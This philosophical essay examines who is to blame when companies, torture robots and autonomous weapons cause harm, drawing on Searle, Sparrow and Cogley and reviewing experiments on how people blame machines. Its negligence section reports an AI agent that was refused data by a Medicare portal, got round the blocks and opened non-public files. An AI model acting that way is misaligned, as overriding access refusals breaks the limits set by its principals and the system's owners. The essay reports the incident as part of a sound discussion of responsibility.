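Suppose that a company, Acme, hid a leak in 1970 and that everyone involved is now dead. People in the town may still blame the company. They don't mean today's staff, some of whom weren't born at the time. They may partly mean the dead managers, but they want an apology, which they know the dead can't give. Today's staff can. They can understand what the company did and feel ashamed of it, as people often do about groups they belong to, even if they had no part in it. So blaming Acme isn't always shorthand for blaming particular people, but it may still make sense only because people in the company can understand the blame and feel ashamed.

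### A company of rule-followers

Imagine that Acme gradually replaces its employees with clerks like the man in Searle's room, whose rules are so good that nobody outside the company notices. Acme starts with the man who stamps the invoices, and his departure hardly matters. Then it replaces the compliance officer, who used to read about leaks and imagine what they would do to people downstream. Her replacement sends the board the same warnings without knowing that they are warnings. Finally, Acme replaces the directors with clerks who vote by making marks that mean nothing to them.

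Björnsson and Hess say that Acme will pursue its goals as long as its members do their tasks, "for any reasons, or no reasons at all". If the rules can fully replace the old staff's judgement, their account seems to imply that the company of clerks is as capable of guilt as before, and just as blameworthy if it poisons a river. Searle would say that the company no longer understands anything and that its paperwork does not amount to real guilt.

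Pettit (2023) lists five elements of group agency, including that the members acquiesce and that they authorise a voice for the group. It is difficult to see how the clerks could authorise anyone to speak for Acme when they don't know it exists. On this view, the clerks wouldn't form a group agent, though they might still be parts of some other kind of agent, as neurons are.

The company of clerks is the same case as the torture robot, but with more men inside. It also resembles Ned Block's thought experiment in which each member of a huge population does the work of one neuron. The whole system might understand what it was doing, as the systems reply suggests. But the fact that people blame companies doesn't show this, because those companies have staff who understand what a poisoned river is.

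After the change of staff, Acme would still have a bank account, so a court could fine it and compensate its victims, just as juries once used deodands to help widows. The people who installed the clerks would be to blame for any harm they had good reason to expect. The change would not alter what the old Acme had done. But if the new Acme wrote to the town about the 1970 leak, nobody at the company would know the letter was an apology.

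A company could also replace only some of its staff with AI. The agenda of a July 2025 workshop, the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), lists a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a group agent made up of humans and AI can be blameworthy. If Acme kept one employee who understood the warnings, it would matter a great deal whether that employee could act on them. A director could close the production line. If the employee were a cleaner who had found the warnings in the bins, nobody at Acme would both know about the poison and have the power to stop it.

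## Robot interrogators and autonomous weapons

A prison that let a machine question its prisoners could end up in the same position as Acme. The machine might hurt a prisoner without knowing it, while the only people who could switch it off were in another building and didn't know what it was doing. If the machine can't be morally responsible for the prisoner's suffering, we have to decide which of those people is, or accept that nobody is.

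### The legal definition of torture

McAllister (2017), in *Stranger Than Science Fiction*, begins with the scene in *Star Wars* where Darth Vader interrogates Princess Leia using a torture droid, and asks who is responsible for what the droid does. The real machines her law review article describes are much milder. In 1983 the CIA tried out a program called Analiza, which stored what its subject said and probed for his weak points, but he could end the interview by switching it off. When McAllister was writing, Canada's border agency was testing a kiosk that asked travellers questions and checked their eyes, voice and posture for signs of lying. She expected more capable machines to follow, and thought the law against torture wasn't adequate to deal with them.

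The most important treaty is the UN Convention against Torture, which the General Assembly adopted in 1984. Article 1 defines torture by four elements. Someone must suffer severe physical or mental pain. Someone must inflict it intentionally. They must do so for a purpose, such as getting information or a confession, punishing the victim or intimidating him, or for a reason based on discrimination. A public official, or someone acting in an official capacity, must inflict the pain, instigate it or at least acquiesce in it.

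Suppose a police officer sets the torture robot on a suspect to make him confess:

| Element | The robot | The officer |
|---|---|---|
| Severe pain | Causes it | Causes it through the robot |
| Intent | Has none | Means to hurt the suspect |
| Purpose | Has none | Wants a confession |
| Official involvement | Holds no office | Is an official |

If Searle is right, the robot doesn't meet the conditions of intent and purpose. It may stop hitting the suspect as soon as he confesses, but only because it has a rule to do so. The officer meets every condition. He never touches the suspect, but neither does someone who turns the handle of a rack, and the fact that his instrument has no mind doesn't excuse him.

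The Convention's definition of torture isn't a good guide to blame. If a man used the robot on his neighbour for fun, this would not meet the definition, because no official was involved. But he would be at least as much to blame as the officer.

The definition is harder to apply when nobody meant the prisoner to suffer. Suppose the police buy a machine that questions suspects and controls the heat, light and noise in their cells. After a few hundred interviews, it learns that people confess sooner if they haven't slept for four days, and it starts keeping them awake. The suffering is severe and the police get their confessions, but no human being decided to inflict it. Until an officer reads the machine's records, the prisoner is a victim of something very like torture, but there is no torturer. If the officer reads them and lets the machine carry on, he has acquiesced, and perhaps we can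 say that he is intentionally inflicting the suffering from then on.

Governments have exploited the requirement of intent even without robots. When the United States ratified the Convention in 1994, it said it understood torture to require a specific intent to cause severe pain. Lawyers in the Bush administration later argued in secret memos that an interrogator who knew he would cause severe pain was not torturing anyone unless the pain was his precise objective. On that reading, the officer with the records could defend himself by saying he only wanted confessions.

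Other authorities require less. McAllister says recklessness can be enough, and cites a case from British-occupied Germany against Nazis who had led two people through a small town behind a pig cart, with humiliating signs round the victims' necks. The court thought it was enough that the men must have realised they might be taking part in violence and injustice. The case is much older than the Convention, so it doesn't settle what Article 1 means. But by a similar standard, the officer would be guilty if he suspected what the machine was doing and chose not to look.

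### A ban that doesn't depend on intent

McAllister draws on Searle to argue that a robot could torture a confession out of a prisoner without understanding that this was torture. She also describes Dennett's opposing view and treats the question as open. She worries that guilty people could escape responsibility on either view. If robots have no intentions, a court may find that there was no torture. If people come to believe that robots do have intentions, officials can blame a rogue machine. The second danger seems more political than legal, since two people can be guilty of the same torture, and presumably so could a person and a machine.

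McAllister considers two existing kinds of liability. One, product liability, would make the robot's designers and programmers pay. She doubts that they could always predict what a complex machine would do, especially in interrogation, where people already dispute which methods are lawful. She also thinks that a fine, which the firm's insurer may pay, is a poor response to torture.

The other is command responsibility. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under his control if he knew or should have known about them and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or report them. McAllister thinks "forces" could include robots. But large programs have millions of lines of code, and nobody on the team that writes one knows all of the code, so it may be unclear what the commander should have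 known. It may also be unclear whether to charge him or the senior officials who chose to deploy the robot.

The rule also assumes that someone under the commander has committed a crime. If the crime requires intent and the robot has none, the commander may have had no crime to prevent. Handing the robot over for prosecution would also make little sense.

McAllister therefore proposes supplementing the Convention with an Additional Protocol that would ban the use of autonomous machines for torture. The test would be what happened to the prisoner, not what anyone intended. The protocol would include statements that using robots in interrogation may foreseeably lead to human rights violations and that the people behind the robots will be liable. It would also cover robots that officials use only as a threat, since a prisoner alone with a machine may believe that only a human being could show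 him mercy. Governments would have to meet again whenever changes in the technology made the rules out of date.

This would help the suspect whom the machine kept awake, because nobody would have to prove intent. But a test based only on conduct would cover too much. A surgical robot that set a prisoner's broken leg without anaesthetic, because none was available, would cause him severe pain, but we don't call that torture because the purpose is to help him. McAllister's emphasis on foreseeable harm suggests a narrower rule, under which officials are liable if they use a machine for interrogation when they have good reason to expect it to abuse someone. That seems fair, although it would be odd to call a careless official a torturer, so a separate offence would be more accurate.

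She anticipates the objection that the Convention is already good enough. It requires governments, for example, to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment that falls short of torture. She replies that the Convention didn't stop the CIA from torturing people with human interrogators, so we can't rely on it to control robots. But a government whose lawyers could find a way around the Convention might find a way around the Protocol too.

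### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

Intent raises a different problem if the machine has something like intentions of its own. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. This isn't a mistake. The machine knows that they want to surrender, and it has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners is expensive or that it wants revenge for the "deaths" of other robots. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks whom we should try instead, and argues by elimination:

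1. It is wrong to use a kind of weapon in war if we typically can't justly hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. When an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, the candidates are its programmers, the commanding officer and the machine.
3. We can't justly hold the programmers responsible, because they could neither control nor predict its choice.
4. We can't justly hold the commanding officer responsible, because her orders didn't determine its choice.
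5. We can't hold the machine responsible, because it can't suffer punishment.
6. So it is wrong to use autonomous weapons of this kind.

The first premise comes from Sparrow's view of what we owe to our enemies. He says that if we kill them and nobody takes responsibility for the decision, we are treating them like vermin. He also thinks their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that nobody will be responsible for some accidents in war, but he objects to weapons that make this normal, such as landmines, since the soldier who lays a mine doesn't decide who will step on it.

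Armies could avoid the problem by having a human approve every attack, but Sparrow doubts this would last. Combat is getting faster, an enemy can jam the radio link to the operator, and an army that waits for human approval will be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. Human approval may also mean little, because a fighter pilot who makes the final decision to fire may still depend on a computer to tell him which nearby planes are hostile.

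Sparrow agrees the programmers would be to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong people. And if the machine learns from experience, it may make choices they neither intended nor foresaw. He thinks blaming them for these choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Sparrow admits that the case for holding the commanding officer responsible is stronger. When she orders an artillery barrage, she accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place, and she is responsible if they do. If an autonomous weapon were merely unreliable, we could hold her responsible in the same way. But armies want these weapons because they can choose targets intelligently. Sparrow thinks that the more the machine itself makes the choice, the less fair it is to punish the officer for it.

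### Why Sparrow excludes the machine

Sparrow takes being morally responsible to mean being an appropriate target of praise or blame, and therefore of reward or punishment. We could dock a guilty robot's wages if it had any, lock it up, send electric shocks through its damage sensors or destroy it, but he thinks none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered. Gears grinding for lack of oil wouldn't be enough. The robot's suffering would have to move us as a person's does. If we punished a robotic aircraft for dropping a bomb and later found out that another aircraft had dropped it, we would have to feel that we had done the robot a serious wrong.

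Sparrow doesn't think machines will ever meet this standard. If they did, they would be moral persons, and we would have to mourn them as we mourn soldiers. There would then be little point in sending them to war in place of soldiers.

Linking responsibility to suffering seems to be a mistake. We normally decide first whether someone is to blame and then what to do about it, and sometimes there is nothing we can do. Under Sparrow's test, a company could also be responsible only through its staff. And the test leaves out the simplest reason not to blame the torture robot, which is that it doesn't know what it is doing and bears nobody ill will. That reason applies whether or not punishment would make the robot suffer.

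Sparrow's aircraft is different, because in his story it knows the full situation and has a reason for killing. If it really knew that the soldiers had surrendered, and understood why killing them was wrong, Semler would presumably say that it was to blame whether or not it could suffer. If it had only internal states that work like knowledge and a desire for revenge, Searle would say that nothing in the aircraft decided to kill anyone. But then it is less clear why the aircraft's "choice" should excuse the people who sent it.

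Sparrow holds that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This isn't true of people. If a gangster hires a killer, the killer decides for himself to pull the trigger, but the gangster is still guilty of murder.

Sparrow's best support for the principle is a comparison with child soldiers. A boy of ten with a rifle makes decisions that his commander doesn't fully control, but he is too young to be fully responsible for them. Sparrow thinks robots will be in this position for the foreseeable future, too autonomous for us to hold their users responsible, but not autonomous enough for us to hold the robots responsible. He says that when an army of children kills civilians, nobody is responsible for the deaths. But most of us would blame the man who gave the boy a rifle, because he knew there would be victims even if he didn't choose them, and we would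 blame him all the more for giving it to a child.

Sparrow says that if something has little or no autonomy, any responsibility for what it does falls on the person who put it in a position to do it. The basic torture robot has little or no autonomy. If Searle is right, perhaps the same is true of every machine that merely runs a program, however clever its behaviour, because it has no aims of its own. In that case, Sparrow's reason for excusing the commanding officer would no longer apply, and she could be excused only in the ordinary way, by showing that she couldn't have known.

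### The wish to punish somebody

In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017), Danaher calls Sparrow's paper the classic statement of the responsibility gap argument. A year earlier, Danaher had argued that robots would also create a "retribution gap", which the philosopher Zac Cogley explains in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*. Danaher thinks people are innate retributivists, who want wrongdoers to suffer because they deserve to. If a robot kills someone, people will want to punish somebody, but the robot won't seem to deserve it and there may be nobody else who does.

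A responsibility gap depends on whether anyone meets the conditions for blame, while a retribution gap also depends on whether people want someone punished. If the soldiers' families wanted only an explanation and a pension, there could be a responsibility gap without a retribution gap. The wish for retribution could also remain even if someone was slightly to blame. For example, if an engineer carelessly skipped one test, a reprimand would hardly satisfy the families of thirty men who were trying to surrender.

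One danger is that people will find a scapegoat, such as a programmer who did nothing wrong. Danaher also suggests that if robots often cause harm that nobody deserves to suffer for, people may start to doubt that desert is what justifies punishment. Cogley replies that this might be no bad thing. (How far people really do want to punish machines is a question for experiments.)

An army could always have somebody to punish if it held commanding officers strictly liable, which means punishing them for what their robots do even if they weren't at fault. This might make officers more careful about using robots. But as Cogley says in reply to a similar suggestion by Stephen Kershnar, someone can be held accountable without deserving it. An officer who took every precaution would go to prison so other people could feel that justice had been done. Strict liability is much easier to defend when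 it only means paying compensation, because paying for a loss doesn't imply that anyone is a criminal.

### Blaming people for their own part

Negligence covers more of these cases than Sparrow suggests. Like the landowner above the cottage, a designer who releases a learning machine without limiting its targets can't plead that she didn't know exactly what it would do. Neither can an officer who sends a weapon he knows is unpredictable to a place where soldiers are likely to surrender.

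Sparrow objects that it is unfair to hold the officer responsible for a choice she didn't control, but we can hold her responsible for her own choice to send the machine. She would then be guilty of recklessness, not of murdering prisoners. This still leaves a kind of gap, since nobody is guilty of anything as bad as the massacre. But such gaps are common when people take risks with other people's lives. If a driver looks at his phone and kills a family of five, we don't think that he is guilty of five murders or that some of the blame is left unassigned.

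In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues against Sparrow that we can determine who is responsible by looking at the military chain of command. Suppose one officer approves an autonomous aircraft for use, another decides where units may fly it, and a third orders the attack. Each can be to blame for doing their own job badly. Their blame may also grow over time. Once the aircraft has bombed one surrendering column, everyone who hears about it knows this can happen, and anyone who sends up the same model the next day has a much weaker excuse. But if each officer makes only one small, understandable mistake, their shares of the blame may not add up to much.

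People already expect human beings to answer for what software does without instructions. In June 2026 an agent from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was researching Australian spending on medicine when a statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance system, refused it some information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent got round the blocks and opened non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. The Prime Minister said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", which makes it sound wilful, but the company had to answer to a parliamentary inquiry. At the hearing on 6 October, described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and admitted that the company's response had not been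 good enough. OpenAI had learnt of the breach in August but didn't tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public address. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that, according to government papers a minister released on 23 November, the Prime Minister's office heard about the breach nine days after that email. It adds that the breach has strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. Even if nobody at OpenAI could have foreseen what the agent would do, people there decided when to report it, and they can be to blame for the delay.

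### Harm that is nobody's fault

Even when everyone has been careful, a robot will sometimes kill somebody it shouldn't. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Cogley also discusses, think this needn't be a moral problem. Suppose engineers rightly build a bridge to withstand the worst storm in 500 years, and it collapses under heavy traffic in the worst storm in a thousand. Nobody is to blame, because nobody had a duty to build a stronger bridge. Simpson and Müller would allow an army to use autonomous weapons if the weapons put non-combatants at less risk than an all-human army would and the risk was as low as the technology allowed. Fewer people would then die, though some of the deaths would be nobody's fault.

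In The Gradient, Cogley objects that we don't treat human soldiers like this. If an army trains a battalion so well that it commits fewer war crimes than any before it, we still blame the soldier who shoots a prisoner. This is true, but we blame him because he knew what he was doing and chose to do it. If a robot has no more of a mind than a bridge, it is more like the bridge than the soldier. Cogley's objection applies only to robots that make choices much as soldiers do, and these are the robots he has in mind.

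Sparrow could say that the bereaved families are still entitled to an answer. But on Simpson and Müller's view, the army can give them one. It can tell them who approved the weapon, what tests it passed and why it went wrong, and if this account is true, the army has not treated their relatives like vermin. The account may be false, though, and an army investigating itself has an obvious motive to find that nobody was at fault.

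This defence is less convincing for interrogation. Suppose tests show that the machine that controls the cells will torment one prisoner in every thousand, while human interrogators torment two. Prisoners as a group would be safer with the machine. But an official who installs it after reading the test results knows that it will eventually cause someone severe suffering, and he would find it difficult to deny that he acquiesced in it. The Convention allows no exceptions to its ban on torture, even in war. It would be better to let the machine ask questions but not control the heat, light and noise.

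### Punishing a robot that feels nothing

Cogley thinks Sparrow was wrong to rule out holding the machine responsible. He expects that any robot that can deal with people in complicated situations will have to learn from criticism, as we do. So he imagines a military robot with "machine guilt", a state that represents what the robot did wrong and how serious it was, and changes how the robot judges similar situations. The robot would feel no pain. It would understand only the moral questions that came up in its work, just as AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, can play Go but not chess.

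He argues that such a robot could deserve blame because blaming it could serve the usual purposes of blame. When we blame people, we judge that they acted wrongly, and the robot can act wrongly. We also try to get them to acknowledge it, and the robot can do that too, by telling us that it was wrong and is changing its ways. Like Björnsson and Hess, he is concerned with the function of guilt rather than the feeling.

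Cogley accepts that punishment may, by definition, require harming someone, so he writes "punishment" with an asterisk when he means what we would do to the robot. We might disable or destroy it to show that we condemn what it did. He says this could achieve most of what we want from punishing people, such as teaching the robot and other robots not to do the same thing and showing the enemy that we take their deaths seriously. We may have to hurt a human offender to make him feel guilty enough to change, but this robot could change without being hurt. If the only thing missing is the pleasure of making a wrongdoer suffer, Cogley thinks we should be suspicious of that pleasure.

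This is a good reply to the claim that only suffering matters. But he admits that we might build the robot to correct itself as soon as we tell it that it has done wrong. We then wouldn't need to punish it to improve it. We could also send the correction to every other robot of the same model, which we can't do with soldiers. Destroying the robot would teach it nothing. The remaining reason to punish it is to send a message to other people, and an army could do that by apologising, paying the families and grounding its aircraft.

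Cogley's argument does not apply to the basic torture robot either, because the robot has no machine guilt. If its makers added some, Searle would say that they had only given the man in the Chinese room more symbols to match. The robot might print "I was wrong to hurt him" without believing that it had hurt anyone.

Véliz thinks that punishing a robot "would be mere staging". We could lock it in a cell, but losing its freedom can't be a punishment for something that doesn't value freedom. She and Sparrow agree that we can't punish what can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible, but Véliz regards algorithms as tools and says that people are responsible for the tools they make and manage. Her view fits the torture robot better, though a person who has taken proper care of a tool is not to blame for every accident with it.

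Her worry about designers and users escaping blame applies to punishment too. Cogley doesn't intend to let them escape, since he says that programmers and commanders who did wrong should also be punished, but the worry is still reasonable. Destroying a robot costs its owner money, as a deodand did, but an army would probably rather scrap one of its aircraft than put a general on trial.

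## Experiments on how people blame machines

An army that scraps a robot after a massacre is counting on the public to blame the robot. Sparrow assumed the public wouldn't, and wrote that "we typically baulk at the idea" of a morally responsible machine. Researchers have tested this assumption, mostly by telling participants stories about robots that do harm, and in one case by having a robot cheat participants out of money.

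### A robot that refused to pay

In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 40 undergraduates each spent about fifteen minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot. Robovie offered to shake hands, talked about bonsai trees and asked the student to move a ball out of its way. The student then played a scavenger hunt, with a $20 prize for finding seven items within two minutes. The researchers had made the game so easy that everyone would find more than seven, but Robovie always announced that the student had found only five.

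Most of the students argued with the robot Robovie, and some accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012). In interviews afterwards, 26 of the 40 students (65 per cent) held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. They held it less accountable than a person who did the same thing, but more accountable than a vending machine that kept their change.

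A hidden operator controlled Robovie's speech and movements, so the robot hadn't decided anything itself. Like the torture robot, it had a person behind it, but unlike the man in Searle's room, the operator understood the conversation. The students thought they were talking to a machine that worked by itself, so their answers are still evidence of how people judge such machines.

Many of the students credited Robovie with a mind. Ackerman reports in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* that about three-quarters believed it could think and be forgiven. Half said it was conscious, but only about 30 per cent thought it had emotions. So at least six of the 26 students who held Robovie accountable did not say it was conscious, and at least about 14 did not say it had emotions. Those students seem closer to Semler's view than to Véliz's, although some may have been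 unsure what Robovie felt. One student said it could be "programmed to act upset, but he's not like really upset".

The comparison with the vending machine is less informative than it looks, because the students had met Robovie and lost $20, but they only imagined a vending machine that failed to give change. They might have held the vending machine more accountable if it had talked with them for fifteen minutes and then kept a $20 note. The university's press release also reported the researchers' view that the laws of armed conflict should take account of the moral accountability of robots. But how forty students reacted to losing $20 tells us little about how soldiers' families would react to a massacre, and even less about what the law should say.

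### Jarvis and the groundwater

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, compared a person, a company and a robot that all did the same thing. They recruited 614 people in the United States through an online marketplace and kept the answers of the 513 who passed an attention check and took enough time. Each participant read a story about Jarvis, the person, company or robot that manages potato fields for a farming company called Shill & Co. and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater.

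The story had twelve versions. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, which can make its own decisions". Jarvis either knew about the pollution or didn't. Either the season was dry and many people nearby became seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody did. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved. They also rated how strongly they agreed that Jarvis knew it would pollute the groundwater, and that it wanted to.

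The table shows how much of the variation in people's ratings each factor explained, after setting aside the variation that the other factors explained.

| | Wrongness | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Jarvis knew | 18.9% | 21.9% |
| Whether anyone became ill | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot | 0.1% | 3.8% |

Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution affected people's judgments far more than whether Jarvis was a robot, an employee or a company. People thought the action was about equally wrong whoever did it, and they blamed the company about as much as the employee. Stuart and Kneer describe the blame as relatively similar for all three, but people blamed the robot somewhat less than the other two in every case except the one where Jarvis didn't know about the pollution and nobody became ill.

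Participants also seemed willing to say that the robot knew what it was doing. When the story gave Jarvis this knowledge, they agreed that it knew, whether or not it was a robot. On average, they didn't think that any version of Jarvis wanted to pollute the water. In an early draft of the paper, Stuart and Kneer had predicted that, given the chance, people would say the robot knew only figuratively. So they asked participants to rate four descriptions on one screen: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" in inverted commas, that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. People didn't favour the weaker descriptions for the robot any more than for the employee.

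Stuart and Kneer suggest that the way people talk about robots can gradually lead them to blame robots. It is convenient to say that a self-driving car "wants" to change lanes when it signals, an example of Dennett's intentional stance. Someone who talks this way may come to believe that the car really has desires, and then that it can be to blame. Stuart and Kneer think their results show that people mean it when they say a robot knows something, because people don't take the statement back.

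This conclusion is too strong, because participants had already read in the story that Jarvis knew. Someone who reads a fairy tale will agree that the wolf knew where the grandmother lived, even when she could say instead that it "had information", but we can't infer from this what she thinks of real wolves. A better test would describe only what the robot did and let people decide whether it knew.

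### Less blame for more harm

People blamed the robot less when the neighbours became ill than when the rain saved them. People usually blame a human more when things turn out badly, and Stuart and Kneer call this reversal the inverse outcome effect. Their main explanation is that once somebody has been hurt, people look for a human who is really responsible, so they play down what the robot knew and how much it was to blame. Another possibility is that people blame in order to teach. When nobody is hurt, they would want the robot to be more careful next time, but when somebody is hurt, they would rather teach the person who put it in charge.

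The evidence for the reversal is weak. The difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when it didn't. The evidence is much stronger that a bad outcome affects blame differently for robots than for people and companies. Stuart and Kneer also cite a contrary study by Hong, who found that people blame an AI driver more than a human driver for the same accident, and that the difference grows with the harm.

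If the effect is real, it could matter to engineers. Suppose a farm robot learned from what people said about its work, and people scolded the robot when the rain saved the village but shouted at the manager instead when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer worry that such a robot could learn to prefer greater risks to people's health.

### Harsher or more lenient than with people

People seem to blame machines more than human beings in some cases and less in others. In several experiments by Bertram Malle and colleagues, which Stuart and Kneer review, roughly 60 to 70 per cent of participants were comfortable blaming artificial agents. Some of these experiments used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Participants thought diverting the trolley was less wrong for a robot than for a human being, and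 they blamed the robot more for not diverting it. They may expect a robot to save as many lives as possible, but be more forgiving of a person who is unwilling to kill.

The machine's appearance also affected how much people blamed it. When Malle's team compared several machines in the trolley problem, people blamed a humanoid robot about as much as a human for failing to divert the trolley. They blamed a mechanical-looking robot and a computer in a box more than the human.

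Hong and Williams found that people blamed an AI and a human official equally for basing a parole decision on racist assumptions. Shank and DeSanti told people about a beauty contest in which an AI judge picked almost only women with lighter skin. People were willing to call what the AI did wrong, but across all seven of their stories, fewer than half said that a moral violation had occurred. *Perceptions of violations by artificial and human actors* (2022) reports that people blamed artificial agents less than humans for every kind of wrong it covered, from causing harm to betrayal. People were also more likely to say that nothing wrong had happened when the agent was artificial.

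These results don't support Sparrow's claim that people typically hesitate to hold machines responsible. But they don't show that people regard machines as fully responsible either. Someone who gives a robot some of the blame for a crash may see it as only partly responsible, as she would a careless ten-year-old.

According to Stuart and Kneer, Swiderska and Küster found that people were less likely to attribute mental states to robots that behaved cruelly than to robots that behaved kindly. This contrasts with the reaction of the person who sees the torture robot at work and concludes that anything so evil must have a mind. People judge cruel human beings in much the same way as cruel robots, so cruelty may make people less likely to recognize a mind. But cruel human beings do have minds, so people's reluctance to attribute mental states to a cruel robot isn't a good guide to whether it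 has any.

### Planning and feeling

Philosophers disagree about whether a being without feelings can be to blame. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) provides evidence about what other people think from a survey of 2,399 people. Participants compared thirteen characters, two at a time, and judged which was more capable of things like feeling pain or planning. The characters included a frog, a baby, an adult woman, a man in a persistent vegetative state, God and a sociable robot.

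The answers fell along two dimensions. The researchers called one experience, which covers capacities such as feeling pain and pleasure, and the other agency, which covers capacities such as planning and self-control. People thought God had a great deal of agency and little experience. They rated the robot above a dog or a baby on things like planning and thought, but below a dead body on experience, according to Econlib (2017), an economics website.

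Bower reports in *Two dimensions of mind perception* that participants thought characters with a lot of agency deserved punishment if they did wrong, while they wanted most to avoid harming characters with a lot of experience. This is close to the distinction between moral agents and moral patients. Gray and Wegner (2009) say in *Moral typecasting* that people see moral agency and moral patiency as matters of degree. For example, people hold an adult responsible more often than a child, but see the child as more vulnerable.

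If people connect punishment with agency rather than feeling, they might be willing to blame a robot that they think feels nothing. But the pattern came from thirteen characters, only one of which was a robot, so it doesn't show that anyone wanted to punish the robot. It also doesn't show that people would blame something with no mental states, because planning and self-control, as people ordinarily think of them, involve beliefs and desires.

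Other research suggests that feelings do matter to people's judgments about responsibility. In "When Do Robots Have Free Will?" (2020), Eddy Nahmias, Corey Allen and Bradley Loveall described humanoid robots to people and asked what the robots could feel, whether they could reason, and whether they had free will and could be responsible. People who credited the robots with conscious emotions also tended to credit them with free will and responsibility. The researchers suggested that this is because nothing can matter to a being without feelings, which is close to Véliz's view that such a being can't value anything. But some people may simply be more willing than others to attribute capacities of any kind to robots, so this correlation doesn't prove that people think responsibility requires emotions.

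The two sets of results may be compatible. People might be willing to punish only beings that can plan, and, among those, hold the ones with feelings more responsible. That would also fit their view of babies, who feel a great deal but can't plan.

In *Perceived Morality of Robot and Human Transgressors*, Georgiou, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) gave different backstories to robots that had done something wrong. People thought that robots with an emotional backstory knew more about morality and had stronger desires than other robots. So people seem to share Véliz's idea that feeling and moral understanding go together. But a backstory could mislead people, because a manufacturer could write an emotional one for any machine, including the torture robot, without changing anything inside it.

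None of these experiments used a current language model, so they don't show whether people judge today's chatbots as they judged Robovie. Robovie needed a hidden operator to make conversation, whereas a chatbot can converse on its own, apologise at length and explain what it did wrong. People might blame it more because it seems to understand, or less because it has apologised. People who use chatbots every day may also have firmer opinions about what chatbots are than students had about a robot they had just met.

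### Wanting to punish a machine anyway

"The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems" (2021), by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, reports two studies with 3,559 participants in total. Participants wanted to punish automated agents for causing harm, although they didn't credit the agents with the mental states that normally justify punishment. They also didn't believe that punishing the agents would deter anyone or give a wrongdoer what it deserved. And they were unwilling to let the agents own property, which would make fining them difficult.

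This supports part of Danaher's prediction of a retribution gap. People seem to want somebody or something to suffer consequences when a machine does harm, even if they can't say what good it would do. They may want to express anger, as a man does when he kicks a car that won't start. Or they may want an official statement that what happened was wrong, which is one of Cogley's reasons for "punishing" robots.

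It is also the closest any of these studies comes to showing that people blame a machine they think is mindless. But some participants may have taken "punish" to mean only switching the machine off so that it couldn't hurt anyone else.

### What people mean by a four out of seven

Some participants may be blaming a machine in the causal sense rather than the moral one, as a man blames a traffic jam for making him late (Stuart and Kneer's example). A student who rates Robovie's responsibility at four out of seven may only mean that the robot was a large part of the reason she lost the money.

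Kahn and colleagues tried to separate the two senses. Their *Coding Manual for the Study* (2013) includes one scale for how responsible Robovie was and another for how accountable it was, and the interviewers had an example to explain the difference. Stuart and Kneer asked how much blame Jarvis "deserves", which is harder to read as purely causal. Researchers could check more directly whether people mean only causation by asking them to rate a flood on the same scale. If people gave the flood a three, a three for a robot would be little evidence that they blame it morally.

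An average can also hide disagreement. If two-thirds of people give a robot a blame rating of 1, meaning none, and the rest give it 7, the maximum, the average is 3. A reader could wrongly conclude from that average that people generally blame the robot a little, when most don't blame it at all.

### Whether people are blaming a mindless machine

Many participants who blame a machine think that it knows what it is doing. Among the 181 people who read about Jarvis the robot, those who agreed more strongly that it knew about the pollution also tended to blame it more (a correlation of 0.57). Stuart and Kneer also cite a study by Voiklis and colleagues, in which people justified blaming a robot as they justified blaming a human, by referring to its thoughts, intentions and ability to choose.

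These people seem to accept that blame requires a mind and to dispute only the claim that the torture robot lacks one. They are therefore not counterexamples to the argument against blaming the robot, and the results give some support to the view that our ordinary concept of blame requires mental states.

To test this properly, researchers would need to tell people about the man and his rulebook, and then ask whether anything in the robot knew it was hurting someone. The most interesting participants would be those who answered no and still said the robot deserved blame. The story would also have to avoid phrases like "which can make its own decisions", because they could influence whether participants blame the robot. Neuroscience News' *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame* describes an article by Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, who argue that people are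 more likely to hold a machine responsible if it seems autonomous.

### Stories with nobody else to blame

The students in the Robovie experiment were alone with the robot when it cheated them, because the experimenter had left the room, so there was no one else present to blame. Stuart and Kneer also asked only about their robot, Jarvis. A participant who thought the directors of Shill & Co. were foolish to let a robot choose the fertilizer had no way to say so. She might have given Jarvis a high score because she thought someone should answer for the illness, or a low one because she was angry with the directors instead.

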